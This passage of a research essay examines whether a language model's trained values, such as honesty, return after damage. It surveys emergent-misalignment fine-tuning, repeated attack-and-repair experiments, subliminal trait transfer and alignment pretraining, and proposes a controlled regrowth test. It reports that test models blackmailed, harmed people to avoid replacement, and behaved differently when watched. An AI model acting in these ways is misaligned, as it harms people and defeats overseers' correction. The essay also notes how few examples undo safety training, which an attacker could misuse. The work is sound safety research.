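Such a quick recovery has three plausible explanations. The old assistant character may have survived the bad training and needed only a little further training to become dominant again. The good examples may have taught good behaviour afresh. Or the misalignment may have been so shallow that almost any further training would have removed it.

The follow-up supports the view that the aligned values survived, since it brought the assistant back without any training. An experiment on a smaller model also supports this. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous medical advice. The model became hostile to humans and got simple facts wrong, such as naming Mickey Mouse as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. They then trained it four times through a set of 1,600 questions and answers that took an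 optimistic view of AI. Both the misaligned answers and the factual errors fell back to about their original levels.

The factual errors are especially informative because optimistic answers about the future of AI are very unlikely to mention who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The model must have retained the right answer and started giving it again. The evidence that its earlier attitude to humans also returned is weaker, because the new training data were partly about how AI and people will get along.

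The possibility that good behaviour was taught afresh is harder to rule out, because nobody has trained a suitable control. Researchers would need to give the same 140 examples to a similar model that had never behaved well, then calculate the savings. The closest thing to such a model is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. Most of the good behaviour on their 44 questions must therefore come from something other than safety training, such as pretraining or training to be helpful. This makes a control difficult to build, and makes it less surprising that a few examples unrelated to safety restored the behaviour.

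A reader of Tennant and colleagues' post raised the third possibility, that general text unrelated to AI might have worked just as well by making the model forget its bad medical training. Tennant and colleagues had not tested this. Wang and colleagues' results count somewhat against simple forgetting, which should have let health advice and secure code erase the habit of writing insecure code about equally. Health advice was less effective. This evidence isn't decisive, because secure code also directly teaches the opposite habit.

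The assistant may have survived because the bad training was shallow and barely changed the weights that produce it. If so, the quick recovery is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the value was strong. A researcher could check this by making the attack heavier, for example with 60,000 bad examples instead of 6,000, and seeing whether 140 good ones are still enough to reverse it. Wang and colleagues claim only that light fine-tuning reverses this type of misalignment, not misaligned behaviour in general.

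### What harmless training does by itself

If the old character simply took over again, the model's ability to play characters should have come through the bad training intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times in each role. They defined the model's robustness as

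R = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings, averaged over all roles and questions. A model that always gives the same answer in the same role has a very high R.

After training on insecure code, the four models played their characters less consistently. R fell by an average of 75%, which means that repeated answers varied 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, times as much as before. Costa and Vicente also trained copies of the models on secure code, and R fell by 60% in those, which means that repeated answers varied 2.5 times as much. Most of the loss therefore came from fine-tuning itself. Without the secure-code control, all of it would have looked like an effect of the insecure code.

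The harmful training had some effect of its own. After training on secure code, an answer that varied usually moved by one point on the scale, but after training on insecure code it often moved by two or more. The models' answers also became more extreme. Originally, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. None of the models clearly lost general knowledge, so a broad decline in ability doesn't explain the change.

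Costa and Vicente also looked for signs that the characters had become less distinct inside Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters. They recorded its activations while it prepared to play each of 1,000 roles, then calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ measures how much the activations vary along one direction. PR is 10 if they vary equally along ten directions and not at all along others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is along one direction. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. With one training run per condition, this is only modest evidence that harmful training makes a model's characters less distinct.

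The malicious model also behaves somewhat differently from a toxic character. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves. So bad training may strengthen a nasty character and also blur the differences between characters.

Costa and Vicente did not try to realign their models, so it isn't known whether the models' stability would recover along with their good behaviour. A realigned model might give harmless answers to all 44 of Wang and colleagues' questions and still be much less consistent than the original.

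The secure-code control also affects what should count as full recovery. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3 scored 93 for alignment originally, 61 after training on insecure code and 82 after training on secure code. If the damaged model were realigned with the same amount of secure code and its score rose to 82, it would still be 11 points below the original, but it would match a copy trained only on secure code. The missing 11 points would then be an effect of the repair and should not be attributed to a value that failed to return.

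### Repeated attack and repair

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six ways of fine-tuning a model, first to make it unsafe and then to make it safe again. They used four open models with roughly 8 to 9 billion parameters and counted how many of 1,900 harmful questions each model answered unsafely. This test does not measure broader values. The repair data contained safe answers to harmful questions, so any safety the models recovered was relearned.

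ORPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and also raises its odds relative to the rejected one, was the most effective method of attack. DPO, which uses only the comparison between the two answers, was generally the best at restoring safety, though it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues think imitation works well for an attacker, who has to replace a few stock refusals with specific harmful answers. They think it suits a defender less well because the defender wants the model to prefer safer answers across many situations, and a model that imitates particular safe answers may pick up their wording without learning to prefer safe answers.

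In attacks using LoRA, 13 examples were enough to make three of the four models much less safe. Google's Gemma 2 resisted every method except ORPO.

Zhang and colleagues examined which words each layer of Gemma 2 favoured as the model processed one harmful question. After the LoRA attack, the later layers still favoured words of apology, as they had in the original model. After ORPO, they favoured words about how to carry out the harm. One question is weak evidence, but the result suggests that two attacks on the same behaviour can leave different amounts of it intact. If so, the speed of a later recovery would depend partly on which attack the researchers chose.

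When an attack on Gemma 2 had failed, repairing the model through further safety training with LoRA or ORPO made it less safe. Repair can therefore reduce the safety of an undamaged model, which is another reason to give an undamaged copy the same repair.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 8B five times in a row using ORPO. Over successive rounds, the attacked models tended to be less unsafe and the repaired models less safe, and general ability declined modestly. So the model did not return to its starting point each time, although a single round might have given that impression.

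Later attacks in these rounds had less effect than earlier ones, which is weak evidence that the misalignment itself does not survive repair. If it did, the model should have become easier to corrupt. However, Zhang and colleagues reported how unsafe the model became, not how quickly it got there, and repeated fine-tuning of any kind might make a model harder to change in either direction.

### Values from pretraining

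Emergent misalignment disrupts good behaviour that a model has mostly acquired, or at least refined, in post-training. If models do drift towards their earlier training, values learned in pretraining should last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text about AI. For two versions, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and acted either well or badly.

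They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the remaining 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
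|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 pairs of answers for DPO. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

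This is good evidence that a disposition from pretraining can last through post-training. But the post-training data were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They had little to do with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers, so they did not push hard against the disposition. The models also only chose between two written options, and they were too small for realistic tests of how they would act as agents.

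### Would the earlier disposition resurface?

Tice and colleagues then tested whether dispositions from pretraining would come back under harmless training. They fine-tuned the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left it. If the models were elastic in Ji and colleagues' sense, those rates should have drifted back towards their levels at the end of pretraining.

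This result shows that the good disposition persisted in the model trained on text about aligned AI. It does not show regrowth, because nobody had removed that disposition. The models that started out worse provide a closer test of regrowth, though of a bad disposition. Post-training had made them choose the misaligned option less often, and harmless training did not bring the old rate back.

That seems to conflict with the experiments in which a hundred harmless examples were enough to weaken refusals. The results may differ because the experiments measured different behaviors, since a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without becoming more willing to deceive its developers. The training data may also matter, because familiar data might change a model less than a new task would. Tice and colleagues took their programming examples from the collection that supplied their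 post-training data, and the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions.

Pretraining on text about aligned AI gave no such protection against harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. All became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI said that a ruler of the world should impose absolute censorship. A disposition can persist through hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless training and still be lost after a small amount of harmful training.

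It also isn't clear that the disposition lasted because it came early. In another comparison, Tice and colleagues added the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of the base model's training. This model was trained on about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that received them throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. They trained each version once, so the two-point gap could be chance. It may matter mainly that a model learns the disposition from documents before post-training begins, and starting much earlier may add little.

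### A value that faded

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a very different result with a specific value, compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. They measured compassion with 26 questions on topics such as farming and research ethics, and a second model graded the answers.

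| Unrelated examples so far | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a big advantage at first, but it disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples. The comparison isn't quite even, because the second copy learned from far less text about compassion (0.19 million tokens compared with 5.12 million). That difference might explain the initial advantage in the first row, but not why it disappeared.

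The first copy's compassion score fell from 76.8% to 47.9%, then rose to 52.2% during training that never mentioned animals. Although that rise alone would fit the definition of re-formation, it is not evidence that the value was growing back. The second copy, which had no comparable value to lose, gained 10 points over the same period, more than twice as much, so something in the ordinary training evidently raises scores on this test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also saw a base model's score rise from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after general instruction training, which suggests that part of the score reflects how well a model answers questions.

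Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training to explain why this value faded while the one from alignment pretraining lasted. They added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. They also used far less text, about 5 million tokens compared with more than 5 billion. Either difference could be responsible, and so could the tests, since one study used multiple choice and the other used written answers.

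### Midtraining on written principles

Developers can't easily repeat pretraining, so several groups have tried teaching values in midtraining instead. In one 2026 experiment on constitutional midtraining, researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A control model had the same midtraining without these documents. The researchers tested both models after midtraining, after SFT, and after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems.

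One test gave the models an opportunity to blackmail someone. The models trained on documents about the constitution did so less often than the control at every stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. All the models blackmailed more after SFT, but the gap remained. Without the control, the increase would have looked like the trained value fading.

After midtraining, these models did better than the control on three kinds of tests that put them under pressure: standing firm when a user pushed back, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving the same way whether or not someone seemed to be watching. After SFT, they did no better than the control on any of the three. This matters for a value like honesty, which MASK measures under pressure. The post-training was much smaller than a commercial developer's and included no DPO. No model was taught the same content during SFT instead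 of midtraining, so the experiment can't show that midtraining is a better time to teach it.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how widely a value spreads rather than whether it returns after removal. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordable things, and the second's attributed them to valuing American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper items in areas like art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

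In a more serious test, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and could protect itself by doing harm. Midtraining on suitable principles, followed by training on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the midtraining, training on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

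These large effects show that a value generalised, but not that it would survive later training. They do suggest how midtraining could affect recovery. If identical conversations about cheese can teach two different values, identical repair data might restore different values in two damaged models, depending on which explanations each had been trained on. For example, a few honest answers about medicine might restore general honesty in one model but only careful medical advice in another.

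Baines and colleagues, whose ship-dispatching models stopped following their charter after a few contrary examples, found that midtraining works less well when the documents only describe a behaviour and the model never sees a direct example of it. They also found that midtraining works best combined with suitable fine-tuning and can't make up for serious flaws in later training.

Some tests that researchers describe as measuring depth involve no further training. In Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues let the original model write the first reply in a conversation, then asked the model with the new character to continue. They used a classifier to identify the character from the second reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score was 0.95 after the full training, which included the model's reflections on itself, and 0.79 after only the first part. The new character therefore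 held up well against a misleading start to the conversation, but this again tests tolerance.

None of the experiments on pretraining and midtraining removed a value learned early in training and then checked whether it returned. The models from Tice and colleagues would suit this test because they are public and differ only in their training data about AI. Researchers could fine-tune two of them on bad financial advice, then train both on Python programs and measure how far each recovers.

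In an invented example, the bad advice raises misaligned choices to 70% in both models. After the Python training, the rate falls to 30% in the model that had read about aligned AI and to 55% in the model that had read ordinary web text. Copies that never saw the bad advice stay at 9% and 34%, respectively, after the same Python training. The first model has recovered (70 − 30) / (70 − 9), or about 66%, of what it lost, and the second (70 − 55) / (70 − 34), or about 42%. The documents about aligned AI would then have helped the good disposition return, as well as making it stronger to begin with. If both models recovered the same fraction, the first would still end up better behaved, but only because it started from a better level.

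## What regrowth would and would not show about stability

Suppose someone runs this experiment on the models from Tice and colleagues, and the one that read about aligned AI regains far more of its good behaviour than the other. It would be tempting to conclude that its values are stable. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The perturbation removed the value.
2. The value came back.
3. Nothing in the later data, the prompt or the agent's memory supplied it.
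4. What came back is the same value, and it guides conduct as it did before.
5. Whatever restored it will also work against future changes.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Kapelko's cyclic ablation, for example, doesn't meet the third, because the model recovered by training on false statements.

### Removal is a matter of degree

The first premise, taken literally, makes regrowth impossible. If researchers removed honesty as completely as Deeb and Roger's definition requires, neutral training would have nothing to rebuild it from. So if a value re-forms, part of it must have survived, and a sceptic can say the perturbation only suppressed it.

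Goertzel could accept this, since his experimenter deletes only the explicit goal. But then researchers have to say how much they removed, because a value that returns after they erase most of its traces has passed a much harder test than one that returns after light fine-tuning.

Behaviour won't show how much is left after removal, so researchers also have to look inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for recoverable information in the middle layers of unlearned models, and finds that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained without the forgotten class, and finds that many unlearned classifiers match the retrained ones' outputs but still differ from them internally. For language models, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) combines internal measurements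 with a limited amount of relearning.

Internal measurements can mislead too. Kapelko's model could shift deception onto features that the experiment had already switched off, which made the deception score too low until Kapelko changed the calculation.

Huang and colleagues found a good way to detect effects of earlier training that no longer show in a model's behaviour. They trained models towards safe answers for different lengths of time, then reversed the training and picked checkpoints that all scored about the same as the starting model. When they repeated the original training, the models that had spent longer on it the first time learned faster. Experiments with film reviews and emergent misalignment gave the same result. Models with similar scores had therefore kept different amounts of their earlier training.

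Right after the perturbation, researchers could measure how much less training a spare copy needs to relearn honesty than it took to learn it the first time, to estimate how much honesty was left to grow from. A model could also keep its earlier preferences while behaving as if the perturbation had changed them. If those preferences later reappeared in its behavior, the model would have stopped concealing them rather than regrown them.

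### When a higher score isn't a return

One recent experiment produced what looks a lot like regrowth. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks such as school maths and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. The models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the data, then safer again. After five passes, the two largest were about as safe as before fine-tuning.

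But some of the movement came from the scoring. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began to answer unsafe requests with a single letter or word, and the judge model, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A second judge, which checked for refusals, often gave different results from Llama Guard even on fluent answers. The meaningless answers were mainly a problem with the Qwen models on two datasets, so they don't explain the whole pattern. Still, a claim of regrowth requires discarding incoherent answers and checking that the same recovery appears under different judges.

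Chance can also make a trained value appear to return. Suppose researchers damage 20 copies of a model, all of which have a true honesty score of 34, and test each on 500 questions. The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 30. If they study that copy because it seems the most damaged, its next score will probably be about 34, a gain of four points with no change in the model. Testing it again on fresh questions before the recovery phase would keep them from mistaking this gain for recovery.

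A real gain may still have nothing to do with the value, because further training tends to help any damaged network. Researchers therefore need a sham perturbation, which disturbs the model without targeting the value. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares a steering method with three such controls:

- random directions of the same size;
- directions calculated from the same examples with their labels shuffled;
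- directions adjusted to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

The real directions moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, and all three controls had effects near zero. The last control suits a regrowth test best because it matches the damage done as well as the size of the change.

Sham damage isn't always harmless, however. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions had no clear effect on how often a model declined to answer. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the outcome of interest by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random directions noticeably affected some models, and recommends judging a targeted effect against each model's general sensitivity. Researchers should therefore measure how far the sham-damaged copy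 falls and recovers.

Checking that the model still handles ordinary text is useful but doesn't replace a sham intervention. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026), intervening on attention heads linked to honesty left perplexity on two collections of ordinary text unchanged to two decimal places, and so did intervening on random heads. The unchanged perplexity is evidence against broad damage, but it can't show that the chosen heads have a special connection to honesty.

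### Data that look neutral

Even if the score really has risen, the recovery data could have taught honesty without ever mentioning it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature, describes an effect called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or broad misalignment, writes only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picks up the trait, even after researchers remove every reference to it. Code and maths written by the teacher have the same effect.

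This is a serious problem for regrowth tests, because developers often use a model to write its own training data. If an honest model wrote the harmless examples, training on them might restore honesty to its damaged copy without any human reader noticing why. Filtering the examples may not help. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher answered harmless requests, and another model removed answers that seemed misaligned. Training on the remaining answers still made an aligned student worse.

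It is unclear how often this would matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) then produced the effect when training all the weights by steering the teacher instead of prompting it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to a tendency to hack in an agent task, though that result also depended on the exact set-up.

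The effect occurs only if teacher and student start from the same base model or from base models that behave alike. If a control model that was never honest were built on a different base, it could stay dishonest while hidden signals in the data restored honesty to the damaged model, and the data would wrongly appear neutral. The control has to share the damaged model's starting weights. Using text that people wrote before chatbots existed would also be safer.

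Even a control model that never had safety training may show some of the behaviour. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One of the three, LLaMA 1, refused about half even though it was trained on web text from before ChatGPT. Olmo's base model, by contrast, complied. If a damaged chat model's refusals returned to 48%, they might have returned only to the level set by pretraining.

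Small details of a prompt can also produce the behaviour. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its answer opened with one form of "Okay", and to 0.2% when a paragraph break came before the word. A researcher who changed the format between tests could easily mistake such an effect for regrowth.

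The optimiser is another possible source of regrowth. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent updates and go on applying it. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls, then copied only the running average into a matched model. The matched model did not change at first, but its weights began to shift during later training on other data. In a related experiment, the same running average raised, lowered or hardly affected the preference for owls, depending on the training that followed. Researchers should therefore start the recovery phase with a fresh optimiser and try more than one neutral dataset.

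As a further check, researchers could add a model trained to hold the opposite value. They could push an honest model down to a score of 45 and a flattering one up to 45, then give both the same neutral training.

| Honest model | Flattering model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Each is returning to its earlier behaviour |
| Rises | Rises | The data or pretraining favour honesty |
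| Stays at 45 | Stays at 45 | Nothing is restoring either value |

The first result has another possible explanation. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models rebounded from both safe and unsafe training, so each model here might just be rebounding from its most recent push. Researchers can test this by giving the same push to a model that was never trained either way. If it rebounds as far as the honest model, the return doesn't depend on having been honest.

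Opposite training isn't perfectly symmetrical either. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model that had earlier been trained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The flattering model might therefore respond unusually well to training for honesty, which is a reason to use it alongside the other controls.

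### The same value or a narrower one

An average score can hide a change in what a model values. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral across many prompts. A measure like this could give the same score to a model that is honest half the time about everything and one that is always honest about products and never about medicine. If the original model was the first kind and the recovered model is the second, the score would return to its original level even though the original value had not grown back.

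Values that grow back may still have gaps in contexts that resemble the training that damaged them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

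The difference was much larger in models trained on a mix of the two kinds of data. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test and 25% with the coding prompt. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It behaved well when the prompt was about someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

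A test for the return of honesty should therefore include prompts that resemble the damaging data and prompts on subjects that appeared in neither the damaging data nor the recovery data. It should also vary the pressure to lie. If the original model told customers the truth even when that lost a sale, and the recovered one does so only when nothing is at stake, the value has returned in a weaker form.

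### Will it work next time?

Even a recovery that meets the first four premises has happened only once, after one kind of damage. A later change might destroy whatever the value regrew from. The next training data might also be different, and Xu's results suggest that this could reverse the effect of what remains.

Researchers can learn more by varying how much of a value they remove. For example, a model might regain 80% of what it lost after losing a quarter of its honesty, 75% after losing half, and 5% after losing three quarters. Researchers who tested only the smaller removals would miss the sharp drop in recovery.

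Goertzel's proposal to hold back some kinds of damage and predict their effects is the best available test of the fifth premise, but the predictions need to be compared with a simple baseline. Suppose a model regains 70% after ablation, 60% after added noise and 50% after unlearning. A researcher with no theory would guess the average, 60%, for adversarial fine-tuning. If a measure of regenerative depth predicts 20% and the result is 25%, the measure provides information that the average doesn't. If the measure also predicts 60%, a correct prediction adds little support for the theory.

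Even a successful forecast covers only the kinds of damage that researchers tried, and an attacker can look for others. It also doesn't show whether the value should come back, since a model might undo a justified correction in the same way that it repairs damage.

### Values that can't grow back

Failure to regrow doesn't show that a trained value was unstable before someone removed it. The value might be like tooth enamel, which is the hardest tissue in the body but never grows back.

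*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) grades ten basic values by what it takes to change them. Power and tradition were among the hardest to shift in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and the paper concludes that changing some values would require a full round of pretraining. That is a strong claim to base on the failure of smaller interventions. But even if it is right, once pretraining had removed such a value, there would be no reason to expect harmless fine-tuning to restore it.

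Resistance and recovery therefore need to be measured separately. For example, model A might lose half its honesty after 10,000 dishonest examples and regain none of it, while model B loses half after 50 examples and regains 80% of what it lost during ordinary training. A would be the better choice for a company whose customers might add a few hundred bad examples by accident. B might do better over a long series of small disturbances with ordinary training in between, so neither model is more stable in general.

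A value may also fail to regrow because of a flaw in the experiment. *PRISM*, a 2026 study of how models behave when monitored, argues similarly that finding no effect from steering means little unless the method can be shown to change behaviour at all. The paper checks its method by ablating the refusal direction in a Llama model, which raised compliance by 28.6 points. The equivalent check failed in a Qwen model, so the paper treats that model's steering results as descriptive only. In a regrowth test, researchers could give a separate damaged copy plenty of honest examples. If that copy stays dishonest, the perturbation may have broken something more basic, and the absence of regrowth is weak evidence about the value.

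### A file, an injury and a kitchen

Suppose an agent reads a rule about honesty from a file every time it starts. If an experimenter erases the rule from the agent's working memory and restarts it, the honesty returns at once. Either the file is outside the agent and supplied the value, or it is part of the agent and the experimenter never removed the value. The obvious next step is to replace the rule in the file with an instruction to lie. If the agent obeys, its honesty was only as stable as the file. A locked file with good backups might outlast anything in the weights, but an engineer would learn more about its stability by testing the lock. If the agent keeps telling the truth because of its other memories or its training, it comes much closer to possessing the value in Goertzel's sense.

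Goertzel gives the example of his mother's partner, who lost about 30% of her brain in a car crash and regained most of the lost functions over a couple of years as other parts of the brain took over. Both the damage and the recovery are clear. But people recovering from such injuries get a good deal of help from those around them, who talk to them and correct their mistakes. If such help disqualified a recovery, hardly any human recovery would count.

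The third premise is therefore too strict as it stands. The test should be whether the person regains the ability more easily than someone who never had it would learn it in the same surroundings. The same test applies to models, so a control model that was never honest is more useful than a search for perfectly neutral data. The example also concerns lost functions in general, and regaining speech or movement isn't the same as regaining honesty. A good recovery from one injury also doesn't guarantee recovery from a second, which could damage the parts that took over after the first.

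Suppose a cook gives up swearing during a year away from work, then returns to a kitchen where everyone swears and is swearing again within a week. If the cook had taken a job in a library instead, the habit might never have returned, so it is stable only in combination with the kitchen. If a new cook who had never sworn would take two months to pick up the habit, the returning cook's history explains much of the speed, but the kitchen still explains why the swearing came back at all.

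Something similar could be enough for an AI company. If every round of training includes honest conversations, the company can expect honesty to return after each disturbance, and it may not care whether the model or the data causes the recovery. The cause does matter if customers fine-tune the model on their own data or someone steals it, because the company's honest conversations won't go with the model.

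### How much should one result change our minds?

The value of the controls shows up clearly in a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model holds a value deeply, so that it would withstand many kinds of future change, or only shallowly. In a test without controls, a deep value comes back 90% of the time. A shallow one comes back 80% of the time, because the recovery data often teach it again. If we see a return, the probability that the value is deep becomes

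(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

A return that looks impressive gives us almost no evidence about whether the value is deep. Suppose a controlled test is harder to pass, and a deep value passes it 60% of the time but a shallow one only 10%.

| Test | Probability of a deep value after a return | After no return |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 53% | 33% |
| With controls | 86% | 31% |

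Fewer values grow back in the controlled test, but each regrowth is much better evidence that the value is deep. Failing the test lowers that probability only to 31%, because 40% of deep values also fail, perhaps because they are like tooth enamel, which is durable but can't repair itself.

Repeating the weak test is a poor substitute for running the controlled one. Ten returns in a row would raise the probability that the value is deep to 76% if the tests were independent, but they would not be independent if all ten used recovery data that teach honesty. Because the starting probability also matters, someone who gave the value only a 10% chance of being deep should move to 40% after a return in the controlled test, and could reasonably ask for another experiment.

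### A proposed test of honesty

The following design is a proposal, and all its scores are invented. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 because its base model and training data are public. Researchers would make three versions of the model from the same starting weights. The first would train on documents about AI systems that tell the truth when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The second would train on documents about AI systems that tell people what they want to hear. The third, the neutral version, would train on the same amount of text about something unrelated. All three would then get the same ordinary instruction training, and researchers would repeat the whole process five times with different random seeds.

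Researchers damage some copies of the honest version by ablating an honesty direction in the weights, and others by unlearning. They adjust the strength of the damage to remove a quarter, half or all of the honest version's lead over the neutral one. They do the same to copies of the neutral version to see how far a model recovers without the earlier honesty training. Other copies get a sham perturbation that disrupts unrelated answers as much as the real damage does. The flattering version gets honesty training until its score matches that of the most heavily damaged honest copies.

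The initial measurements exclude one kind of damage, fine-tuning on confident lies. Dubiński and colleagues built a suitable dataset of 6,000 trivia questions with obviously wrong answers. The sham control uses correct answers to the same questions.

In the recovery stage, one set of damaged copies trains on encyclopedia articles and computer programs that people wrote before November 2022, with a fresh optimiser and all the weights free to change. A second set trains on novels from the same period. Undamaged copies get the same training. Other damaged copies train on honest conversations instead, to measure savings and confirm that they can still become honest.

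Researchers test each copy before the damage, right after it and at several points during recovery, always without a system prompt that mentions honesty. The tests include questions about products and medicine, and programming tasks in which the model must report its own failures. Some questions resemble the trivia. As in MASK, researchers first check what the model believes. They discard incoherent answers and use two judges, and people check a sample.

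The main result is the share of lost honesty that the honest version regains beyond what the damaged neutral version gains:

R = (gain of honest version − gain of neutral version) / loss of honest version

If the honest version falls from 60 to 40 and recovers to 53, while the neutral version falls from 40 to 30 and recovers to 34, then R is (13 − 4) / 20, or 45%. With 1,500 questions per test, sampling error alone would give R a range of roughly 20% to 70%, which is one reason for the repeated training runs. The undamaged honest copy should also stay near 60.

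Before running the held-back test, researchers would use the results from ablation and unlearning to forecast what R will be after training on lies, and publish that forecast. They would also decide in advance what counts as a return, for example an R of at least 30% in every subject, and how close the forecast has to be to the measured R.

| Result | What it would mean for stability |
|---|---|
| The honest version passes at several doses and on both recovery datasets, the flattering version drifts back to flattery, and the forecast holds | Strong evidence for it, within the range of damage tested |
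| Honesty returns after ablation and unlearning but not after training on lies | Evidence for it against the first two kinds of damage and against it for the third |
| A small dose removes the honesty, and only honest conversations bring it back | Evidence against it |
| Only a very large dose removes the honesty, and neutral training doesn't bring it back | The value resists damage but can't repair itself |
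| The damaged neutral version gains as much as the honest one, or the sham copies recover in the same way | No evidence of regrowth |
| Even honest conversations don't restore honesty | No conclusion, because the damage was too broad |
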